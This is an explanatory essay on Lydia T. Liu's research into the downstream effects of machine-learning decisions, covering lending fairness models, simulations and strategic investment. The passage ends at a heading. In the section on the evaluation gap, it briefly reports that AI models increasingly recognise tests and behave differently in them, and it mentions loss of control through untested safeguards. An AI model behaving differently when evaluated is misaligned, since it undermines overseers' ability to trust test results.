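# Lydia T. Liu's case for studying the dynamics and downstream effects of machine learning decisions

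## What Liu argues, and how her work came to be funded as AI safety research

Lydia T. Liu, a computer scientist at Princeton University, studies what happens to people after institutions use machine learning models to make decisions about them. She argues that the usual tests of such models miss this. Researchers measure how accurate a model's predictions are on a dataset of past cases, or how evenly its mistakes fall across groups, and judge the model by the result. But lenders, universities and employers act on the predictions, and their actions change the people the predictions were about.

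For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. If she repays it, her credit score goes up and the next loan is easier to get. If she defaults, her score goes down, and she may end up worse off than if the bank had turned her away. Old loan records can show how often the model's estimates were right, but not whether the bank's lending will raise or lower its applicants' scores overall. That depends on whom the bank approves from now on, and on how much a default lowers a borrower's score compared with how much a repayment raises it.

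*Static evaluation* means judging a model by its accuracy or fairness on one fixed dataset, without considering what its decisions change. A *downstream outcome* is what happens to a person after the decision, such as whether a borrower repays or a student graduates. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's decisions change the population or the data that its later decisions rest on. A bank that lends by credit score is in a feedback loop, because last year's loans changed this year's scores. Even a single round of lending, with no feedback loop, can do harm by lowering a group's average score.

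Liu studied operations research and financial engineering at Princeton for her first degree. According to her Princeton faculty page, *Lydia Liu*, she finished her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022 and was then a postdoc at Cornell. She joined the Princeton faculty in January 2024. She doesn't seem to have published a research statement, so her position has to be pieced together from talk abstracts, a blog post, a thesis abstract, an interview and university profiles. Most of these are a few paragraphs long, and some are in other people's words.

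### From fairness criteria to the use of predictions

Liu's argument began in research on algorithmic fairness. Around 2017, much of that field focused on fairness criteria, which are statistical conditions that a decision rule must meet across groups, such as a lender approving the same share of each group. Liu presented an early version of her work to a Berkeley graduate course on fairness in autumn 2017. It grew into *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a paper on lending that she wrote with Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf and colleagues. The paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

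In September 2018 she took the paper to an industry conference that O'Reilly and Intel ran in San Francisco. Her abstract for the talk, *Delayed impact of fair machine learning* (Liu, 2018), complained that researchers had mostly studied fairness in "static classification settings without concern for how decisions change the underlying population". The conventional wisdom was that fairness criteria serve the long-term well-being of the groups they are meant to help. She and her co-authors had found that even with one round of feedback, the common criteria do not generally improve well-being, and that they can do harm where a lender with no fairness constraint would have done none. She concluded that anyone assessing a fairness criterion should measure well-being and model how it changes over time, but she was not yet making a claim about predictive models in general.

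By January 2020 Liu's work also covered how people respond to the rules used to judge them. During an internship at Microsoft Research, she had worked on a model in which individuals decide whether to invest in a qualification, such as job skills, by looking at how an employer or university currently judges people like them. The institution then updates its rule based on the resulting population. In *When bias begets bias*, on Microsoft's research blog, she warned that a system retrained in this way may become more harmful to historically disadvantaged groups. She wrote that a rule's effects often extend well beyond the institution's intended purpose. She called for "a principled view of how different feedback loops arise", which designers could then build into real systems. She described the paper on the model as one step and said that many important questions remained. Later that year NeurIPS,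 a large machine learning conference, held a workshop on "Consequential Decision Making in Dynamic Environments", which Liu lists on her website.

One half of her doctoral thesis, *Social Dynamics of Machine Learning for Decision Making*, combines the lending and investment models. In the abstract, she described the long-term impact of algorithmic decision making as "largely ill-understood" and defined *delayed impact* as the effect of a decision-making algorithm on a population's welfare after the decisions have played out, such as the change in average credit scores after a bank adopts a new loan algorithm. The other half concerns matching markets, where participants pair up repeatedly and learn their preferences by trying, and has little to do with fairness between demographic groups. One participant's experiment can deprive another of a good match, so a learning method that suits each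 participant separately may work badly for the market. Liu designed algorithms meant to bring such a market quickly to a stable state, in which no two participants would both prefer each other to their current partners. As in the loan case, an algorithm's score on its own narrow task leaves out its effect on everyone else. The Banff International Research Station recorded a talk she gave in May 2022 with the same title as the thesis.

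The next shift appears in a talk she gave at Princeton in April 2023, while still at Cornell. The abstract, in Princeton University's *Towards Responsible Machine Learning in Societal Systems* (2023), again starts from lending, hiring and markets, but ends on the gap between optimising predictive models and evaluating the decisions and effects that follow. This is broader than her target in 2018, because the gap exists whether or not a model satisfies any fairness criterion.

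A year later, Liu put it more bluntly in an interview with Julia Schwarz for the Princeton computer science department. Schwarz's *Lydia Liu, an expert on the social impacts of machine learning* (2024) describes the accuracy, robustness and fairness of predictions as things researchers know a lot about after decades of work. Much of Liu's own work is on how people and organisations use predictions. There is so much focus on accuracy, she said, "that what to do with that information sometimes becomes an afterthought". She was then evaluating data-driven advising for college students, where software flags a student at risk of dropping out and a human adviser decides what to do. According to Schwarz, Liu's research has shown that the human effort put into using predictions matters as much as the quality of the prediction tool, and that students' gains never come from the algorithm's robustness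 alone.

That is a strong claim to take from a paraphrase, without figures, in a staff profile. It is also not a claim that the algorithm is unimportant. The research behind it came out the following year as *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which Liu wrote with four colleagues. The paper uses detailed records of advisers' decisions from the treatment group of a trial of college advising known as MAAPS. Universities are adopting such systems to raise graduation rates, but if advisers' judgement is a main source of the benefit, a university that buys the software and spends less on advisers will not get the same benefit as in the trial. Liu also published a paper with Inioluwa Deborah Raji in 2025 on how to evaluate interventions that rely on predictions when a human makes the final decision.

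So Liu's emphasis moved from fairness criteria to people's responses and then to what institutions do with a prediction, though the stages overlapped. She presented a first version of a paper on machine learning in education in 2021, before her thesis, and she told Schwarz that as a graduate student she kept asking herself who a better algorithm was going to help. She objects to stopping at fixed tests, but she hasn't given them up. Princeton University's *Lydia Tingruo Liu*, a list of her recent publications, includes two 2025 papers that, judging by their titles, are about measuring language models, one on mathematics benchmarks and one on the quality of answers in different languages.

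Liu directs the HAIKU Lab at Princeton, which studies how people and AI systems make consequential decisions together. According to the university's *HAIKU* page, as of December 2026 the lab's current subject is long-range dependencies in sequences, or how AI systems handle connections between events that lie far apart. The lab works with social scientists and humanists to study these dependencies in models of people's life courses and in the structure of fictional narratives. The life-course models bear more directly on downstream outcomes than the work on fiction does.

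### The 2019 fellowship

In May 2019, between the lending paper and the Microsoft post, Liu received a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which then worked mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The main record is the funder's grant page, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), so the reasons given there are the funder's rather than Liu's. Open Philanthropy chose eight doctoral students from more than 175 applicants and recommended an estimated total of $2,325,000 over five years, an average of a little over $290,000 per fellow. The estimate depended on future tuition fees and exchange rates.

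Liu's work counts as funded AI safety research in the sense that her grant came under Open Philanthropy's focus area "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy believed that progress in AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had, most likely for the better but with significant risks. It chose fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in putting AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" at the centre of their work. Their mandate was broad: to think through which kinds of research were likely to be most valuable, form a community with like-minded students and professors, and act as they thought best. The fellowship was more a way to support people than projects, and the grant page doesn't link Liu's award to any particular work on catastrophic risk.

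Her profile on the page doesn't mention alignment or catastrophe either. It gives her aim as theoretical foundations for learning algorithms with "reliable and robust performance, as well as positive long-term societal impact", and adds an interest in their "distributional effects in dynamic or interactive settings". The biography for her O'Reilly talk eight months earlier used almost the same wording, which suggests she hadn't changed her interests to suit a safety funder. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy still describes her focus as "long-term societal impact". Her research programme was already under way when the safety funder chose to support it, and the 2018 lending paper had support from a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, a general scheme for science students.

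Two others in the class worked on related problems. Max Simchowitz, also at Berkeley, was a co-author of the lending paper and shared Liu's adviser Michael I. Jordan. His profile mentions learning problems in which the environment reacts to the measurements a system takes. Smitha Milli shared Liu's other adviser, Moritz Hardt, and wanted machine learning systems that are "more value-aligned". She was studying how a system can learn the right decisions when people adapt strategically to it, for instance by changing whatever it measures to get a better result. All three were asking what happens when the thing a model measures changes. The rest of the class was more mixed. Aidan Gomez was trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters and Siddharth Karamcheti was working on language for agents that collaborate with humans, so membership alone is weak evidence of anyone's view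 of AI risk.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its director of communications explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it now works with many donors and that its programmes have become funds which other donors can join.

### Where the two concerns meet and where they part

Liu describes her aims in terms similar to those of AI safety, but she uses "aligned" in a different sense from her funder, Open Philanthropy. In the Microsoft post, she wrote of building AI systems "aligned with the long-term welfare of all people", and in the 2023 abstract, of bringing machine learning into alignment with societal values, which she described as equity and long-term welfare. In a list of research topics for fellowship applicants, which must date from 2021 or later because it mentions Anthropic, Open Philanthropy defined AI alignment as the problem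 of making systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even once the systems are far more capable than the designers.

Even if someone solved that problem completely, and the bank's model did exactly what the bank wanted by picking out borrowers who will repay at a profit, a group's credit scores could still fall. In Liu's cases the system usually works as intended, and the harm comes from what the institution's objective leaves out. This partly overlaps with what Open Philanthropy called reward learning. Its example is a system told to maximise the money in a bank account, which could turn to crime because the goal was too simple. From the borrowers' side, a lender's profit is also too simple a goal, though the lender might not agree that anything has gone wrong.

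Liu's work more closely matches Open Philanthropy's concern about reliability. Open Philanthropy worried that a system trained on one range of situations would perform arbitrarily badly on others it met after deployment. Liu is also concerned with performance after deployment, and adds that the system's own past decisions, as well as outside changes or adversaries, can produce new situations, which a designer might overlook. For example, a hiring rule might discourage one group from training for the job, so that next year's applicants look different.

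Safety researchers now call the general problem the "evaluation gap". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They say this is because test conditions differ from real use, tests miss new domains and novel tasks, top models cluster near the maximum score, and models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. They list field-testing, or trying a system in its real operating environment, as one way to assess risk, and they name assessing "downstream societal impacts" as one of the main goals of risk analysis. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap needs closing promptly.

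That list partly supports Liu. Most of the failures in it would shrink if the test resembled the real world more closely, but the one she describes would not, because even a perfectly representative sample of today's loan applicants predates the new model's decisions. The 2026 report comes closest to her concern in its chapter on systemic risks, which arise from the wide deployment of capable AI across society and do not require any system to malfunction. Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on jobs there, as well as automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. An adviser who accepts every flag on her screen without checking it would be a small example of this bias.

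Bengio and colleagues, however, write about general-purpose AI, such as language models and the agents that developers build from them, whereas a typical model in Liu's work predicts one thing about one person. Their 2025 edition covered bias, but the 2026 edition narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias, privacy and copyright to other assessments. The evaluation gap has become a standard topic in safety writing, but the field's most official survey no longer covers the unequal effects that led Liu to her version of the gap.

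*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, is at the far end of the range and relies on the same gap. The fear is that people lose control of a system because a safeguard rests on an incomplete understanding of the system's behaviour, or because nobody tested the safeguard with the permissions and components of the real deployment. Control can weaken in this way even if the system's capabilities don't increase. Liu has not discussed these dangers in any of the talks, posts or interviews above, and accepting a fellowship with such an open mandate is not evidence of what she thinks about them.

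Texts on AI safety that cite her papers are hard to find. The nearest relative of her work is the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change the thing they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, includes a measure that helps to place her concern and her funder's on one scale. They call it performative power. Take the people a firm deals with, *U*, and the set of actions open to the firm, *F*, such as changes to its algorithm. For each action *f*, compare every person's data as they are, *z(u)*, with what they would be if the firm took that action, *z_f(u)*. Average the distance over everyone, and keep the largest average that any action can produce:

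$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

A firm with no performative power can only optimise against people as they are, so static evaluation misses little. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero. Real firms can have a lot of this power. According to one calculation in the survey, which combines online experiments with assumed traffic shares, Google could use its search rankings to influence about 30% of the traffic to a rival shopping-comparison site.

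The answer depends on whom one counts. A lender with a hundred customers barely moves a city's credit scores, but it may change a great deal for those customers, whose outcomes Liu wants measured. Open Philanthropy had in mind AI systems that might one day account for most of the human influence over the world. Such systems would have enormous performative power, and a test on a fixed dataset would miss most of their effects. But performative power does not capture whether a system is pursuing aims that its designers never gave it, which is the central question of the alignment problem as Open Philanthropy defined it.

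## How a fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to protect

Suppose a regulator requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, one of which has lower credit scores. The bank can comply by lending to more people in the lower-scoring group. If enough of them default, the group's average score may end up lower than if the regulator had done nothing. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and her co-authors built a small model to find out when this happens.

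### The one-step model

The model has two groups, A and B, and A is the disadvantaged one. Each person has a score $x$ and repays a loan with probability $\rho(x)$, which depends on the score and not on the group. The bank's expected profit, averaged over the whole population, is

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{j \in \{A,B\}} g_j \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,u(x)$$

Here $g_j$ is group $j$'s share of the population, and $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of that group with score $x$. The bank's policy is $\tau_j(x)$, the probability that it lends to a member of group $j$ with score $x$. The bank's expected gain from a loan to someone with that score is $u(x) = u_+\rho(x) + u_-(1-\rho(x))$, where $u_+$ is the profit on a repaid loan and $u_-$, a negative number, is the loss on a default.

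The delayed impact on group $j$ is the change in its mean score:

$$\Delta\mu_j(\tau) = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

The only new symbol is $\Delta(x)$, the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at $x$. It equals $c_+\rho(x) + c_-(1-\rho(x))$, where $c_+$ is the number of points a borrower gains by repaying and $c_-$ is the (negative) change after a default. People who get no loan add nothing to the sum. For a given group, both formulas cover the same loans, but one weights each loan by the bank's gain and the other by the borrower's.

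The authors compared three banks. One maximises profit with no constraint. The second must satisfy *demographic parity*, which means lending to the same share of each group, so that $\sum_x \pi_A(x)\tau_A(x) = \sum_x \pi_B(x)\tau_B(x)$. The third must satisfy *equal opportunity*, which means lending to the same share of those in each group who would repay. That share is the true positive rate:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_j(\tau) = \frac{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\rho(x)\tau_j(x)}{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\rho(x)}$$

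Each of the three banks sets a cut-off score, which may differ between groups, to make as much money as its rule allows. The authors acknowledged that separate cut-offs could face legal challenges in practice.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting removes 150. The bank gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Group A has 100 people: 20 repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.5. Group B has 900 people: 810 repay with probability 0.9 and 90 with probability 0.5.

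A loan to someone who repays with probability 0.9 earns the bank 0.5 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) and raises the borrower's score by 52.5 points. At 0.7, the bank loses 0.5, though the borrower still gains 7.5 points. At 0.5, the bank loses 1.5 and the borrower loses 37.5 points. So a loan would help 30 people in group A whom the bank would rather turn away.

With no fairness constraint, the bank lends to 20% of A and 90% of B, and A's mean score rises by 10.5. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. It is cheaper for the bank to raise A's rate to 90% and absorb the losses than to cut B's rate to 20% and give up 630 profitable loans. The bank then lends to 40 people in A's riskiest half, and A's mean score falls by 2.25.

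Equal opportunity is slightly worse. The bank lends to about 94% of the people in B who would repay, so the rule requires it to reach the same share in A. A large part of A's would-be repayers are in the riskiest half of the group, where nobody can tell them apart from the people who would default. To reach 94% of them, the bank has to lend to about 93% of the whole group, and A's mean falls by about 3.2.

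| Lending rule | Share of A that gets a loan | Change in A's mean score | Bank's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% | +10.5 | 415 |
| Demographic parity | 90% | −2.25 | 340 |
| Equal opportunity | about 93% | about −3.2 | about 336 |
| Best for A | 50% | +12.75 | 400 |

Liu and her co-authors drew this relationship as an *outcome curve*, with the share of the group that gets a loan on the horizontal axis and the change in the group's mean score on the vertical. The curve starts at zero, climbs while the bank lends to applicants likely to repay, and bends down as it reaches weaker ones. In the example it peaks at 50%. Lending to between 20% and 56% of A raises its mean score more than the profit-only bank does, which is *relative improvement*. Between 56% and 84%, the mean still rises, but by less than under the profit-only bank. This is *relative harm*, as is lending to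 fewer than 20%. Above 84% the mean score falls, which is *active harm*, and both fairness criteria make the bank lend at rates in this range.

They end up there partly because A is small. If A had 300 members and B had 700, with the same mix of people within each group, each extra percentage point of lending beyond 50% under parity would cost the bank 4.5 on A and earn it only 3.5 on B. The bank would therefore stop at 50%, where A's mean rises by the full 12.75. Under equal opportunity, the bank would also stop at 50% of A. Group B would be worse off, because the bank would turn away many of B's good borrowers.

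### What holds in general

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* proves that either criterion can bring improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the score distributions, the group sizes and the pay-offs. The profit-only bank cannot cause decline if every loan that is expected to make a profit is also expected to raise the borrower's score. With the pay-offs above, this holds when the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from a repayment is higher for the bank (4 to 1 in the example) than for the borrower (2 to 1). The paper treats this as a mild assumption, because a bank loses the sum it lent on a bad loan and earns only interest on a good one. The assumption might not hold for a lender that could recover most of its money by seizing collateral.

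They also found a class of cases in which parity causes active harm but equal opportunity doesn't. If A's scores have the same distribution as B's but shifted down, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, equal opportunity is the more cautious rule. If lending to everyone in A with an above-average score for the group would still raise A's mean, there is a range of group sizes in which only parity causes active harm. The invented example gives the opposite result because its two groups have differently shaped distributions. They concluded that there is no general rule for choosing the better criterion.

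Equal opportunity can also harm group A by making the bank lend too little to it. Suppose A contains a few excellent borrowers and many very weak ones. A bank that only maximises profit may then already lend to a larger share of the people who would repay in A than in B, even though it lends to fewer people in A. Equalising the two shares can mean making fewer loans to A.

The criteria fare better in one result, where the bank systematically underestimates A's scores. The bank then lends to too few people in A, so a rule that raises lending is less likely to overshoot. Suppose the bank in the example mistook half of A's best borrowers for 0.7 risks. With no constraint it would lend to only 10% of A, and any rate between 10% and 70% would be better for the group. With accurate scores, that range was 20% to 56%. Parity would still lend to 90% and do harm, so a rule that offsets the bank's error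 helps A only if it doesn't raise lending too far.

### The experiment on credit scores

To test whether the harm could arise with realistic score distributions, Liu and her coauthors used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850. They compared Black people with non-Hispanic white people, setting the groups at 18% and 82% of the population. They defined a default as falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The basic model assumes that the chance of repayment at a given score is the same for both groups, but here they let it differ by race, as it did in the data.

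The study assumed that a borrower's score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, and that a bank loses either 4 or 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. At 4 to 1, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity and profit-only lending had similar effects to each other and did not lower it. At 10 to 1, no rule lowered it, because the larger loss from a default makes the bank lend more cautiously even under parity.

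The scores and defaults were real, but nobody observed a score changing because of a loan. The experiment shows that the harm is possible with the 2003 score distributions, but not how common it is, since changing one assumed ratio made the harm disappear.

### More than one step

The model covers only one round of lending, although banks lend year after year. Liu and her colleagues gave two reasons. The designer of a system usually knows when someone will next evaluate it and perhaps redesign it, and over longer periods changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of the bank's choices. They added that the model can be applied repeatedly.

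Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues simulated 100 steps of lending in which borrowers could come back for more loans. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that the equal-opportunity bank lent too much to the disadvantaged group and widened the gap in credit scores, compared with a bank that maximised profit. But the group also received significantly more loans, so whether it was worse off depends on whether one judges by credit scores or by loans received.

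They also found that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose a bank lends to 50% of the people who would repay in each of two groups one year, and to 90% the next. One group has 80 such people in the first year and 20 in the second, while the other has 20 and then 80. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no violation, but over both years the bank has lent to 58% of the people who would repay in the first group and 82% in the second.

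Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, replaced the model's fixed list of possible scores with a continuous score. Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied where such a process settles in the long run and found that fixed fairness constraints can either promote equality or worsen disparity, much as in the one-step case. A bank can also aim directly for a fair long-run state. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), simulations that started from FICO credit scores ended with similar lending rates for both groups, but the rates differed widely during the first 20 steps.

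*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the most elaborate recent simulation. The simulation gave 12,000 men and 12,000 women starting characteristics based on census income data. Their wealth grew with each loan they repaid, and each group applied more often as it became richer or won more approvals. A lender penalised for any gap in true positive rates between men and women met its target early and then behaved like a profit maximiser. The wealth gap under this lender ended at about 1,087 in the simulator's units, compared with 1,181 under a lender that pursued only profit. When the penalty applied to the wealth gap itself, the gap shrank to about 47, and the lender kept roughly two thirds of the maximum profit.

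Palit and colleagues present this as a reproduction of the 2018 result, but the mechanism is different. Borrowers in their simulator lose nothing when they default, so too much lending can't hurt them. The gap between men and women opens because men start richer, apply more and collect about four times as many loans each. Measuring outcomes didn't guarantee a good result either. When the lender aimed to raise the two groups' total wealth, or that of the poorer group, women's wealth grew seven to ten times as much as men's, and the gap was larger than under profit-only lending.

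Several models support the warning that a fairness criterion may not deliver long-run benefits, but the ranking of the alternatives differs between them. Compared with equal opportunity, profit-only lending was less harmful in the Google simulation, as measured by the score gap, and about equally harmful in the 2026 simulation, as measured by the wealth gap. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating such systems, adds that the bank's pay-offs also affect long-term fairness, and that results of this kind are only as valid as the underlying model of the environment.

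### What a rejection costs

In the 2018 model, being refused a loan has no effect on an applicant on average. This seems to understate the harm of refusal, since someone who can't borrow may be unable to start a business or move for a job. Liu and her coauthors replied that a refused credit application does little to a person's score compared with a default, and that wrongful rejection still appears in the model as a growing gap between groups. In the example, with no fairness constraint, the gap grows because A's mean rises by 10.5 while B's rises by 47.25.

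They also showed how to include the cost directly. Let $\Delta_p(x)$ be the average effect of getting a loan and $\Delta_n(x)$ the average effect of not getting one:

$$\Delta\mu_j(\tau) = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\left[\tau_j(x)\Delta_p(x) + (1-\tau_j(x))\Delta_n(x)\right]$$

Their results still hold if the advantage of a loan over a rejection rises with the score and the profit-only bank still causes no decline. The second condition matters a lot. If every rejection in the example lowers the applicant's score by 10 points, profit-only lending still raises A's mean, by 2.5, and parity still lowers it. If a rejection lowers the score by 20 points, profit-only lending lowers A's mean by 5.5 and parity lowers it by only 4.25, so parity becomes the better choice. The case against parity therefore depends on rejection doing fairly little harm, which is plausible if harm means a lower credit score but much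 less plausible if it means the effect on a person's life.

### Where the outcome model comes from

Calculating any of this requires knowing $\Delta(x)$. Liu and her coauthors acknowledged this, and added that a bank with a good model of outcomes could skip the fairness criteria and raise the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as possible, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, lending to 50% of A would cost the bank 15 of its 415 in profit, while parity would cost it 75 and leave A worse off.

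Esther Rolf, a co-author of the lending paper, pursued this idea with colleagues in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020). Their method predicts two scores for each person, one for the institution's profit and one for welfare, and selects people on a combination of the two. Prediction errors do limited damage, because the resulting loss is at most a weighted sum of the errors in the two scores. But the method moves much of the difficulty into defining and predicting welfare, as Rolf and her colleagues acknowledge.

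In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), Weber, Metevier and colleagues tried to do without a formula for $\Delta(x)$. Their algorithm, ELF, learns from records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, such as their savings rate two years after they applied for a loan. It reweights the records to estimate what outcomes a new model would have caused. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant a quarter of the time and the new one would approve half of them, each recorded approval of such an applicant counts double. ELF trains a candidate model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test doesn't show with enough confidence that the candidate is fair, ELF returns "No Solution Found". The user sets the acceptable probability of getting an unfair model.

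The guarantee holds only if the old model had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make, so a bank that never lent below a fixed cut-off has no usable records for people under it. The world must also stay the same between the collection of the data and the use of the new model. Weber and colleagues point out that this is hard to meet for their purpose, because measuring a long-term effect takes a long time. It is even harder in a feedback loop, where the bank's own lending helps change the world.

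### Which outcome to count

Even a perfect forecast of credit scores wouldn't settle whether credit scores are what matters. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, argue that formal analysis can't answer such questions, and that researchers often present ethical disagreements as technical flaws in a metric. They want anyone who proposes a fairness rule to state an ethical goal, a way to measure it and the expected downstream effects. They note that a bank that lends only to the wealthy may predict repayment very accurately, while people born into poorer families never get a loan to invest in their own business. On that view, the extra loans in the Google simulation might be worth some loss in average score.

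Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make a broader proposal. They borrow the social welfare function from economics, which here means an average of people's benefits with a weight on each person:

$$\mathrm{welfare}(\pi; w) = \mathbb{E}\left[w(x)\,u(x, y; \pi)\right]$$

In Rosenfeld and Xu's notation, $\pi$ is the policy, $u$ is the benefit to a person with features $x$ and true outcome $y$, and $w$ is the weight a planner chooses. They argue that fairness constraints can equalize benefits but can't express the total benefit. Liu's $\Delta\mu_A$ fits this form, with the change in score as the benefit and all the weight on members of group A. Ordinary accuracy fits it too, if everyone counts equally and benefits only from a correct prediction. Rosenfeld and Xu also insist on scarcity, which the 2018 model leaves out. Its bank never runs out of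 money to lend, so a loan to one person never directly prevents a loan to another.

### Tests on real loans

No one seems to have tested the central prediction on real lending by changing a bank's fairness rule and following the borrowers' scores. Palit and colleagues explain that this is hard because existing credit datasets record what happened under one acceptance rule, and a live trial would be difficult to defend ethically or under fair-lending law, since it would use rules that the researchers expect to harm a protected group.

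Studies of real credit data have measured fairness at the moment of decision. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, found that separate cut-offs for lower-income areas can significantly reduce gaps in true positive rates, but they did not track how the additional credit affected those areas. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, examined 211.8 million mortgage applications and the repayment records of 39.3 million loans, and found that six definitions of fairness led to markedly different conclusions. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments.

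Those default rates allow a rough check on the 2018 numbers. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150, a loan raises the borrower's expected score whenever the chance of default is below one in three. The average default rate for Black borrowers in the mortgage data was far below that, so a lender would probably have to lend well beyond its current customers before the group's mean score fell. How far is unclear, because refused applicants are likely to be riskier than approved ones and the data has no repayment records for them.

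## How people respond to a decision rule, and what retraining does next

In the lending model, people change only after the bank has made its decision about them, but people can also change beforehand. A teenager who thinks that good universities rarely accept people like her has less reason to study, and the universities will later see fewer strong applicants like her. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) presents the investment model from Liu's Microsoft internship, which treats this as a cycle. People look at how an institution treats their group before deciding whether to qualify, and the institution then updates its *assessment rule*, which it uses to judge from observable features whether a person is qualified. The cycle reaches an *equilibrium* when the rule and people's responses to it no longer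 change each other.

The idea comes from economics. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, studied employers who see a worker's group and a noisy signal of ability, such as a test result, before assigning the worker to a better or worse job. Employers who believe that few members of a group are qualified demand a higher test result from that group. Fewer of its members then find it worthwhile to become qualified, and the belief comes true, even if the groups started out identical.

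In Coate and Loury's 1993 model, the signal is a single number that relates to qualification in the same way for both groups. Liu's team allows any number of features, which can differ between equally qualified people from different groups, for example because referees describe competent men and women differently. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out that the groups in the 1993 model do not affect each other. The institution in Liu's model normally applies one rule to everyone, so its response to one group changes the other group's prospects.

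### When it pays to qualify

A member of group $a$ invests in a qualification if

$$w\left(\mathrm{TPR}_a(\theta) - \mathrm{FPR}_a(\theta)\right) > C$$

Here $w$ is the reward for being accepted, $C$ is the person's cost of qualifying and $\theta$ is the current rule. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of the group's qualified members that the institution accepts, with qualified people replacing the people who would repay in the lending model. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of the group's unqualified members that it accepts. The incentive to qualify depends on the gap between the two rates rather than on TPR alone, because an unqualified person also has some chance of getting the reward.

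Suppose acceptance is worth $6,000 and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly across people from $0 to $10,000. In one group, the institution accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people. Qualifying raises a person's chance of acceptance by 80 percentage points, which is worth $4,800, so 48% of the group invests in qualifying. In another group, the rule is less accurate, accepting 70% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people. Qualifying is then worth $2,400, so 24% invest. With a perfect rule, 60% of either group would invest.

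### Differences between groups

Liu's Microsoft post illustrates the first cause of bad equilibria with university admissions. Qualified students score above 1200 on the SAT in one group and above 1500 in the other. The university starts with a cut-off of 1400, so it rejects some qualified students from the first group, and fewer members of that group invest in their studies. The next year, fewer qualified applicants score between 1200 and 1500, so the university raises its cut-off to 1500, which discourages the first group even more. The new cut-off matches the second group's threshold exactly, and the university has no reason to lower it.

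It could also have settled in the other group's favour. In an example from the 2019 paper, restated here for a test marked out of 100, qualified members of the first group score above 40 and those of the second score above 80. The reward and costs are as above. With a cut-off of 40, 60% of the first group qualifies but only 30% of the second, because half of the second group's unqualified members get in anyway. With a cut-off of 80, the university rejects two thirds of the first group's qualified members, so only 20% of that group qualifies, compared with 60% of the second.

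Both equilibria are stable. A third, at a cut-off of about 57, where 43% of each group qualifies, is unstable. If the cut-off is slightly higher, the university will next set it at 80, and if it is slightly lower, at 40. So a small accident early on can determine which group falls behind.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern even when neither group had higher scores and the two differed only in which combination of features marked a qualified person. An institution that gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses on an unqualified one ends up favouring one of the groups. It does better there than at the balanced equilibrium, so it has no incentive to preserve the balance. If it loses more on an unqualified person than it gains from a qualified one, it never settles on one rule. It adopts the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified members, that group invests more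 while the other invests less, and the institution switches back.

### When no rule can be accurate

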